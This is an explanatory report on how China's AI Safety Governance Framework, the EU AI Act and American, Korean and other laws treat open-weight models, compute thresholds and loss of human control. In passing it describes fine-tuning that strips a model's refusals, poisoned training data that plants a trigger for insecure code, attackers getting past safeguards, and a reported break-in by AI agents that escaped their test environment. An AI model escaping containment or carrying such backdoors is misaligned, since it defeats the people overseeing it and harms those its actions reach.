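# How national AI safety frameworks treat open-weight models and loss of human control

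## The frameworks, their legal force and the terms they use

An AI safety framework sets out the dangers a government expects from advanced AI and what companies, officials and users should do about them. These frameworks differ widely in legal force. The European Union's AI Act is a statute enforced by fines. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee has revised every September since 2024, is guidance. The United Kingdom has no statute for the most advanced models, and its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' agreement.

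The dangers on the lists overlap a good deal. One is that a model will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Another is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address both, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the second version of the Chinese framework, Framework 2.0, also includes both and adds a discussion of how AI may affect employment.

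Many of the usual remedies depend on a company running the model and being able to step in, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the company's involvement.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. Training adjusts them until the output is useful. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

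Most people use AI without access to the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends text through a programming interface, and the company's servers run the model and return an answer. The company can add safeguards (technical measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously) outside the model, such as a filter that screens requests, a log of who asked for what, or a block on an account. An open-weight release puts the weights file itself online, usually on a repository such as Hugging Face.

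The developer, or "provider" in EU law, is the organisation that trains a model and first releases it. Anyone who then changes the model is a modifier. Most modifiers use fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. A deployer is an organisation that uses the resulting model in its own work or services. The developer of a served model keeps some technical control over modifiers and deployers. Once the weights are public, the developer has only the licence and whatever enforcement a court will grant.

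The most obvious loss is the ability to recall a model. CFG writes that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely. The developer can delete its page and the repository may cooperate, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again. This also limits legal remedies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions. A developer can comply by switching off a model it serves itself, but an order to recall published weights can reach only the developer and perhaps the hosting site.

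The developer also loses sight of how people use the model. A company can notice if a customer spends a week asking its hosted model about pathogen cultivation, but not if the same person runs a downloaded model at home. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, describes developers' main strategy as defence-in-depth, which combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive. This matters because, in the tests that the update cites, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can rely only on the safeguards built in during training, and these are part of the file that an attacker can download. CFG notes that fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour at minimal cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken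 its safety training by accident, without standard evaluations detecting the change.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still log and filter their traffic as closely as any developer. But the company and its regulator decide whether it does, and someone with bad intentions can choose a host that doesn't or run the model themselves.

Third, a developer that publishes a model's weights loses the power to update every copy. When a company that serves its own model discovers that a certain phrasing gets round the safeguards, it can change the model or the filter once, and every user has the new version at the next request. A developer of published weights can only issue a corrected file and hope that users adopt it. Open-source software has a similar problem with security patches, but its users want the patch because the flaw exposes them to attack. A model's safeguards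 mostly protect other people, so someone misusing an old version has no reason to replace it.

The important decision therefore has to be made before the upload. CFG worries that without systematic testing in advance, governments will learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have misused it. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. So the case for caution rests on a forecast about stronger models, and estimates of how soon those will arrive depend partly on how progress is measured. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that open-weight models lag the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year. If that roughly holds, a government that sees an alarming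 capability in a closed model has only months before something similar is available for download.

Many people want open weights because of these same properties. Users can inspect the model, adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment. Hugging Face used it because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work.

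### Open-weight and open-source

"Open-weight" means that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, run them and modify them, while "open-source" means that the licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the model freely.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is open-weight but not open-source. Its weights can be downloaded, but Meta's licence sets conditions. For example, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask Meta for separate permission. OLMo 2, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, is open-source by any definition. It has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the institute published the training data and code along with the weights.

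Many models fall between these two. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, meets the licence requirement because it carries the equally permissive MIT licence. However, DeepSeek did not publish the training data, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls an AI system open source only if its developer provides the training code and a detailed account of the data.

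Official texts use these terms more loosely. Framework 2.0 uses "open-source models" where the concern is plainly the availability of weights, and Sheehan and Singer use "open-source" and "open-weight" almost interchangeably when they discuss it. The licence does not affect whether a release can be reversed, because even a restrictive licence cannot recall weights that are already public. But it can greatly affect a developer's legal duties, because the EU grants its exemptions to models released under free and open-source licences.

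### Reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. They give the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, let it write out long attempts, and reward those that end correctly. Over many rounds, the model learns habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, without anyone writing the steps for it. Its ability depends on both its training and how much computation it uses to answer, since longer working, or a vote among many attempts, tends to give better answers. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 shows both effects. For an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone, training raised the share of correct answers on a 2024 American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the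 majority answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024 with o1, which it kept on its own servers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with public weights and results close to o1's. People could now download a strong reasoning model and decide for themselves how much computation to spend on an answer. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's output, the smallest of which run on an ordinary laptop.

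R1 had visible effects on policy. Sheehan and Singer say Framework 2.0 responds to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds lightweight open-source models that lowered the barrier to entry, which fairly describes R1's smaller versions. CFG uses R1 to show how little one company's caution achieves when another company applies a different standard, or none. In May 2025 the American developer Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying high CBRN risk, while an updated R1, which CFG says scored higher on aggregate capability benchmarks, was free for anyone to download. CFG admits that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk measures, so the comparison cannot show that R1 was as dangerous.

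### The instruments and their status

The texts differ more in vocabulary than in subject matter. The EU uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products, and "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable of these models. American state laws use the term "catastrophic risk" for mass-casualty or very costly harm to which a model materially contributes. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which helps explain why a cybersecurity committee writes China's AI safety framework.

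| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Binding or voluntary | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Standards committee TC260 and the emergency response centre CNCERT-CC, under the Cyberspace Administration of China | 15 September 2025 | Voluntary technical document | Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 |
| EU: AI Act | European Parliament and Council | In force August 2024; general-purpose model rules from 2 August 2025 | Binding | Commission enforcing the model rules since 2 August 2026 |
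| EU: General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary | In use as one way to show compliance |
| EU: guidelines on general-purpose AI models | European Commission | July 2025 | Not binding; they set out how the Commission reads the Act | In use |
| US: executive order on AI | President Trump | June 2026 | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for companies | Administration has finalised the testing framework |
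| California: SB 53 | State legislature | Signed September 2025 | Binding | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | State legislature | Signed December 2025 | Binding | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | State legislature | 2025–26 session | Binding | Enacted |
| UK: no frontier statute | Government, with the AI Security Institute | Institute founded November 2023 | Voluntary testing; existing sector laws bind | No frontier-AI statute |
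| South Korea: AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Passed December 2024 | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Diet | May 2025 | Statute without penalties | In force |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | November 2025 | Voluntary | Guidance |
| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Infocomm Media Development Authority | January 2026 | Voluntary | Guidance |

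The latest version of China's framework is 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents it as an update that keeps the earlier structure of risk categories, technical responses and governance measures. The article does not mention any withdrawal of 2.0, but a non-binding document hardly needs repealing, and regulators will probably now use 3.0. Its main addition concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

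South Korea's act has so far been weaker in practice than it looks in a table. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary critical of the government, says the law is organised around ten "high-impact" fields of use, such as health care, hiring and lending. The commentary reports only ten or so requests for a ruling on whether a system falls under them.

In the United States, it is unclear whether the state laws will survive. Yao and Lin (2026) report in *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the administration's March 2026 framework targeted the patchwork of state rules, and that the White House planned to work with Congress to turn the framework into federal legislation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data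 centres. This has probably made it harder to turn the framework into law.

### What happens to a company that ignores each kind

Ignoring Framework 2.0 carries no penalty of its own. The official announcement, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee, and Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect China to convert such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says that the successor version is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products.

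Technical standards are a step closer to law. In China, a code beginning "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard and plain "GB" a mandatory one. The country's safety requirements for generative AI services are GB/T 45654—2025, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from them, though it may struggle to satisfy a regulator who judges it by the standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a note that casts doubt on how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. By contrast, Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard. *The Standard* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents.

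The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary in a narrower sense, because a company that refuses to sign it must still meet every duty in the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed nothing. Meta's refusal is lawful, but the company must prove its compliance some other way, without an agreed template.

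Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, under the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, if the response is inadequate, evaluate the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can go further by restricting a model's access to the European market and fining its provider.

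The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of the powers taking effect. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the office and 29 August was a Saturday. More than 30 companies received questions about missing summaries of their training data, and a separate set of requests covered safety and security. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to be ready to move on to evaluating models, removing them from the market and fining providers.

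Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance with the act. That deadline would apply to the original DeepSeek-R1.

Japan's AI statute has no penalties. Under it, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy and relies on official advice and publicity when they don't.

The American executive order requires even less. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the order set up a programme under which companies may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies can decline without breaking any rule. Those 30 days would matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because they are the last point at which a company could still respond to a bad test result by keeping the weights private.

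Export controls forbid transfers abroad without a state licence, whereas safety statutes mostly regulate how a company develops, documents and sells a model. A breach of a safety statute usually begins a process of questions and corrections, but an unlicensed export is an offence even if no harm follows, and the penalties can include prison. Posting weights on a public website makes them available in every country at once, so an export control on weights must either exempt publication or require permission before it. A proposal in China would require export licences for model weights. In January 2025 the United States issued a narrower rule, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to start complying.

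## How China's Framework 2.0 moves from a list of risks to technical standards

China already had binding rules on generative AI when Framework 2.0 came out in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, was in no hurry to write more. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC instead keeps its influence by updating the framework every year. This works because TC260, the committee that publishes the framework, also writes many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260 can add a risk to the framework's list one September and start work on a standard for it soon afterwards.

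CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, led the drafting of Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance and involved research institutes and companies. TC260 published it as one of its technical documents. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments, along with leading laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. So some companies helped write the framework behind standards that will later affect them. Alibaba had a particular interest in the passages on open-source models because it publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models.

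### Risks, countermeasures and governance measures

Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks in three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model inventing facts or leaking personal data. Application risks come from how people use it, such as to make deepfakes or commit fraud. Derivative risks are the wider effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists job replacement, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education among these. Sheehan and Singer also mention emotional dependence on AI systems.

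Framework 2.0 then pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. Geopolitechs lists explainability, adversarial training, watermarking and kill switches among these countermeasures. Adversarial training addresses inputs that attackers craft to push a model into a wrong answer. The developer collects such inputs, trains the model to handle them, and attacks it again to see whether the training worked. Watermarks address deepfakes by letting a platform recognise a picture or video as AI-generated.

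Not all of these countermeasures remain effective after an open release. Adversarial training changes the weights, so every copy has its benefits until someone removes them by fine-tuning. A kill switch needs an operator, and whoever downloads a model becomes the operator of that copy.

The governance measures, which are for governments and whole industries, include legislation, ethics reviews, ways to trace AI-generated content, shared databases of risks, and better security for open-source software and supply chains. Sheehan and Singer single out the call for a national system of AI safety assessment. Many of the other measures depend on it, since a regulator can't enforce a countermeasure without some way of checking whether it works. Sheehan and Singer consider the science of measuring AI risks immature in China and elsewhere.

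Framework 2.0 has more than thirty safety guidelines for the four stages of a system's life: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. Developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. Organisations deploying a system should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs and watermark the output. The framework advises users to keep sensitive data out of their prompts and not to rely too heavily on the system.

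### Grading a system

Nearly thirty risks are too many for developers to treat with equal care in every product, so Framework 2.0 also has a scheme for grading risk. SESEC gives the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Framework 2.0 calls on regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme to their field. Sheehan and Singer find it rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and any worked example requires some judgement.

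Take a hospital that downloads an open-weight reasoning model, fine-tunes it on old case notes and uses it to sort arriving patients by urgency:

- **Level of intelligence:** fairly high. The model can reason about unfamiliar cases, although it only advises the staff and can't order tests or treatment itself.
- **Nature of application:** serious. A wrong answer could delay urgent care.
- **Scale of application:** small. One hospital uses the system, and its doctors would probably notice a run of strange results.

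"Considerable", the middle level, seems about right. If a provincial health authority installed the same system in 200 hospitals, the model and the task would be the same, but a single flaw could affect patients across the province on the same day, and "major" would be easier to defend. If the first hospital used the model only to draft its staff newsletter, the risk would be low.

The same weights could therefore receive three different grades, and the developer that published them might not know about any of the three uses. When a developer uploads a model, it can measure the model's capabilities, but it can only guess at the application and the scale. The title of the national standard that TC260 is preparing, "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", suggests that it will grade uses and not base models. That is sensible for a hospital regulator but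 much less help to an official who wants to know whether a powerful new model is safe to publish, because there is no application to grade yet.

### What changed from version 1.0

TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024, also during the annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) presented it mainly as a set of principles, with an analysis of where risks come from. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

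The official text of the first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), has two classes of risk. This supports SESEC's account that derivative risks were added only in Framework 2.0, and contradicts Geopolitechs, which finds all three of Framework 2.0's classes in the first version. Version 1.0 did include some of the social effects, but listed them under applications.

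The new class made room for a longer discussion of employment, which version 1.0 had mentioned only briefly and ambiguously. Framework 2.0 also contains much more on open-source models and on catastrophic risks, including weapons and loss of human control, and adds an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. Version 1.0 had introduced only the general idea of grading.

Version 1.0 addressed its safety guidelines to particular groups, such as developers and users. Framework 2.0 arranges them by stage, which Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes as a move from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle. This suits a company that trains, deploys and operates its own model, because it can follow the guidelines from beginning to end. With an open-weight model, the developer may handle only the first stage, while others handle the remaining three.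 If the developer leaves a defect to be caught at deployment, the people deploying the model may not know to look for it.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Grading | General idea only | Five levels, three factors | Five levels, with the principles in an appendix |
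| Safety guidelines | By type of actor | By stage of the life cycle | By stage of the life cycle |
| Main additions | – | Open-source models, employment, catastrophic risks | AI agents, robots, regulatory sandbox |

TC260's next revision, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), adds an appendix on AI agents and a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out a product under supervision. According to OhmyNews, the sandboxes have entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which a company is not liable.

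The drafting group changed too. Xinhua reports that TC260 organised the work on version 3.0 with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, among others. The announcement doesn't mention CNCERT-CC, though its list of participants is open-ended.

### The passages on open-source models

The Chinese government has generally supported open-source models. Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative discussion of these models' risks.

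One worry is that defects spread from a base model to everything that people build on it. For example, someone might poison a model's training data so that a certain phrase makes it write insecure code. A company that fine-tunes the model on legal documents has no reason to test that phrase, and the fine-tuning may leave the behaviour intact. If so, every product that uses the company's version has the same flaw. Defects can also come from more than one source. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, so they could inherit defects from either the original weights or R1's answers. This is the less novel of the two worries, because Version 1.0 already had a short clause on flaws passing from foundation models to downstream ones.

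The other risk is deliberate misuse. Framework 2.0 warns that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious ..." A gang that wants a model for writing scam messages can fine-tune a capable free one until it stops refusing, so the gang doesn't need the money to train a model from scratch.

Framework 2.0's one technical countermeasure against these risks is to strengthen "the assessment of security flaws propagation" from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The wording doesn't specify who should carry out the assessment or what happens after a bad result. An assessment might still catch some inherited defects if the developer did it before release or the modifier did it before building anything. It would do very little about malicious models, because criminals won't submit them for testing.

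Sheehan and Singer nevertheless consider the acknowledgment of misuse significant. It was a change for a government that had mostly encouraged open models, but progress since then looks slow. Wang Zhiwei works at the CAC data centre that helped to draft version 3.0. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he says that China still urgently needs regular professional testing to check for polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Framework 2.0 had asked for better assessment a year earlier. The law professor Wen Yuheng told China Central Television, in an interview excerpted by China Daily, that version 3.0 calls for stronger management of open-source safety and supply chains. Framework 2.0 had already included similar governance measures.

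China's leaders have also given developers mixed signals. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Within a day, it led a prominent ranking for web-interface programming. The next day, President Xi Jinping gave a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai, urging it to "encourage open-source" but also warning about how AI was advancing. A company reading Framework 2.0 alongside that speech would have little reason to hold back a release.

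### From the framework to standards

The first framework led to a plan for standards within months. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which set out the existing and future standards that China would need to put the framework into practice. By October, according to Sheehan and Singer, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect. This is the clearest case so far of a topic in the framework becoming a requirement for companies.

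Work on at least one Chinese AI standard began before the framework, though. The national standard on generative AI services, which CSET has translated, appeared in April 2025 and took effect that November. It had a predecessor from TC260, and CSET dates a preliminary draft of that document to October 2023, almost a year before the first framework. The standard covers services, so it is a poor fit for a developer that only publishes weights and leaves others to run the model.

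TC260 followed up Framework 2.0 more quickly. Ten days after its release, the committee invited organisations to help draft the standard on classification and grading. In January 2026, its secretariat released TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) as a draft for comment. The title roughly means "guidelines on the security of AI applications: general principles". The draft belongs to a series of practice guides, which explain laws and standards and have less formal weight than a national standard.

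The organisations behind the draft include data and research centres belonging to the authorities for health, education, transport, broadcasting and emergency management. Two of the largest state banks also took part, as did Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and ByteDance's cloud business. Framework 2.0 had asked sectoral regulators to adapt its grading scheme, and many of these organisations would have to apply such a scheme in their own fields. Their participation suggests that the request reached the relevant bodies, though it doesn't guarantee good rules.

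China has since given standards for AI agents priority over standards for open-weight models. OhmyNews reports that China has issued GB/Z 185-2026, which covers giving AI agents an identity. The code "GB/Z" marks technical guidance, a step below a recommended standard. China has also begun to draft a mandatory standard on agents, which would go much further. None of the standards mentioned here deals specifically with open-weight models.

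According to OhmyNews, the framework is meant to lead to national standards, then to detailed rules for each industry, and finally to how companies grade their own systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) links this to research by Zeng, Liang and Zhang on how Chinese AI governance moved from "soft law first" to combining soft and hard law. Officials can try out an idea as guidance and make it binding once they know companies can comply. But this takes time, and a standard that arrives two years after an open-weight release has no effect on the copies already in circulation.

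Standards can also start with industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told China National Radio that trade bodies can bring users and security companies together to write group standards, some of which may later become industry or national standards. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that under version 3.0, companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. This is much more specific than Framework 2.0's sentence on assessment.

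### Voluntary commitments by Chinese companies

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The commitments include having teams responsible for safety, testing models before release by attacking them as a hostile user would, and being more open about safety practices. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking them. The promise to test before release is the most useful one for open-weight models.

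The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes defences against AI risks as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult, and calls for a systematic plan of action that companies can follow.

More specialised guidance has come from researchers. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published the second version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published that November, cites both this document and the government's version 3.0. So people working on open-weight risks use the official framework, but they have had to write the detailed guidance themselves.

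Companies may follow such guidance for commercial reasons. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen argues that a company that adopts version 3.0's recommendations will earn more trust from its users. This incentive is probably stronger for a company that sells a chatbot to the public than for one that gives away model weights, because the people who end up using the weights may never learn who trained the model.

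### Domestic guidance or diplomacy

Some evidence suggests that China wrote the framework with foreign readers in mind. The drafters say they produced version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. Every version has an official English text. According to China Daily, a CNCERT-CC official said Framework 2.0 would support cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, and Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an official explainer of the framework, said it brought China closer to international norms. The framework has also drawn attention abroad, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes it among the voluntary frameworks that set out shared expectations for managing AI risks.

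China's diplomats have also used version 3.0. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson cited it one day after its release, when journalists asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. Xi was due to visit Washington later that month. Parts of the text read more like foreign policy than engineering. OhmyNews notes that version 3.0 lists supply disruptions from other countries' export controls as an inherent risk of AI, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides.

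Sheehan and Singer nonetheless conclude that Framework 2.0 is mainly for domestic use. The CAC released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, and China then used the UN meetings to launch a different AI initiative. Geopolitechs likewise expected the CAC to focus on its domestic system while a new international body, the WAIO, represented China and its allies abroad. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classifies the first version as applying mainly to the private sector.

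The standards work is better evidence than any of this. Announcing a framework in two languages takes very little effort, while drafting standards takes up the time of ministries, banks and technology companies, and few foreign governments will read the results. Diplomacy seems to be a second use of the framework, one that has grown as AI has become a subject of talks between China and the United States. The two uses can coexist, but they may conflict over open-weight models, because the free models that are part of what China offers other countries also create the risks at home that TC260 has listed.

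### How the risks rank beside political content

Framework 2.0 covers weapons, open-source defects and politically sensitive content, but the three don't carry equal weight in practice. Sheehan and Singer write that control over political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns, and they don't expect this to change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a similar judgement by the Asia Society, a New York-based institute, that China has no formal ranking of risks like the EU's but in effect puts control of information first. Catastrophic risks, by contrast, have entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents.

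The Chinese documents are also more detailed on political content than on open-source models. The earlier TC260 standard on generative AI named more than 30 risks, and CSET points out that it included guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. Framework 2.0 later dealt with inherited flaws in open-source models in one sentence. Version 3.0 keeps the political emphasis. According to OhmyNews, its risks include "cognitive warfare", meaning efforts to manipulate what a population believes, and illegal information that threatens ideological security.

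Open-weight models raise both political and technical worries, because a downloaded model can run without the filters that Chinese online services apply. United Daily News' *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times, says that officials fear this and also worry that attackers could poison a model's data so that it gives politically subversive answers, for instance about protests in China. Testing for such an attack would be much like testing for a hidden security flaw, so political concerns could lead to funding for the assessments that Framework 2.0 asked for. Sheehan also told the newspaper that Beijing would never leave a model open to the public without limits if it could carry out cyberattacks or help to make dangerous viruses.

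## Which models are covered: compute, size, rankings and reasoning models

Framework 2.0 grades a system partly by how it is used, which a developer can only guess before publishing the weights. Laws that put duties on developers need a test based on the model itself. Most of them use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The laws write their thresholds as powers of ten, such as 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 (ten times as many).

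| Jurisdiction | Test | What it decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Whether a model is general-purpose | Commission guidance |
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP | Whether the AI Act presumes systemic risk | In force |
| EU | Commission decision on capabilities or impact | Whether another model also has systemic risk | In force |
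| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | Whether a model is a frontier model | In force |
| New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | Whether a model is a frontier model | From 1 January 2027 |
| California and New York | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Whether a frontier developer has extra duties | As above |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP | Whether a model can fall under the safety duties | In force |
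| China | At least 10^26 FLOP, at least two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking | Whether exporting the model's core technology needs a licence | Draft |

### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act has two levels of general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to tell them apart. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. It chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. The number is only a guide. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

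The upper level is for models with systemic risk, and a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. Developers reserve hardware well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold.

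A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe enough to leave the category. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, because someone who modifies the model can remove its safeguards.

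The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company with customer accounts can count those users, but nobody has to register to run a downloaded model. For an open-weight model, the Commission would probably have to rely on benchmarks and download counts.

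### The American and South Korean threshold

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold for covered models at 10^26 FLOP. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a more complicated test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that it required both 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a further clause, under which a smaller model distilled from a frontier model (trained on its output) also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers then replaced much of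 the text with California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the current definition, which refers to a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's law has no distillation clause, so lawmakers probably removed New York's.

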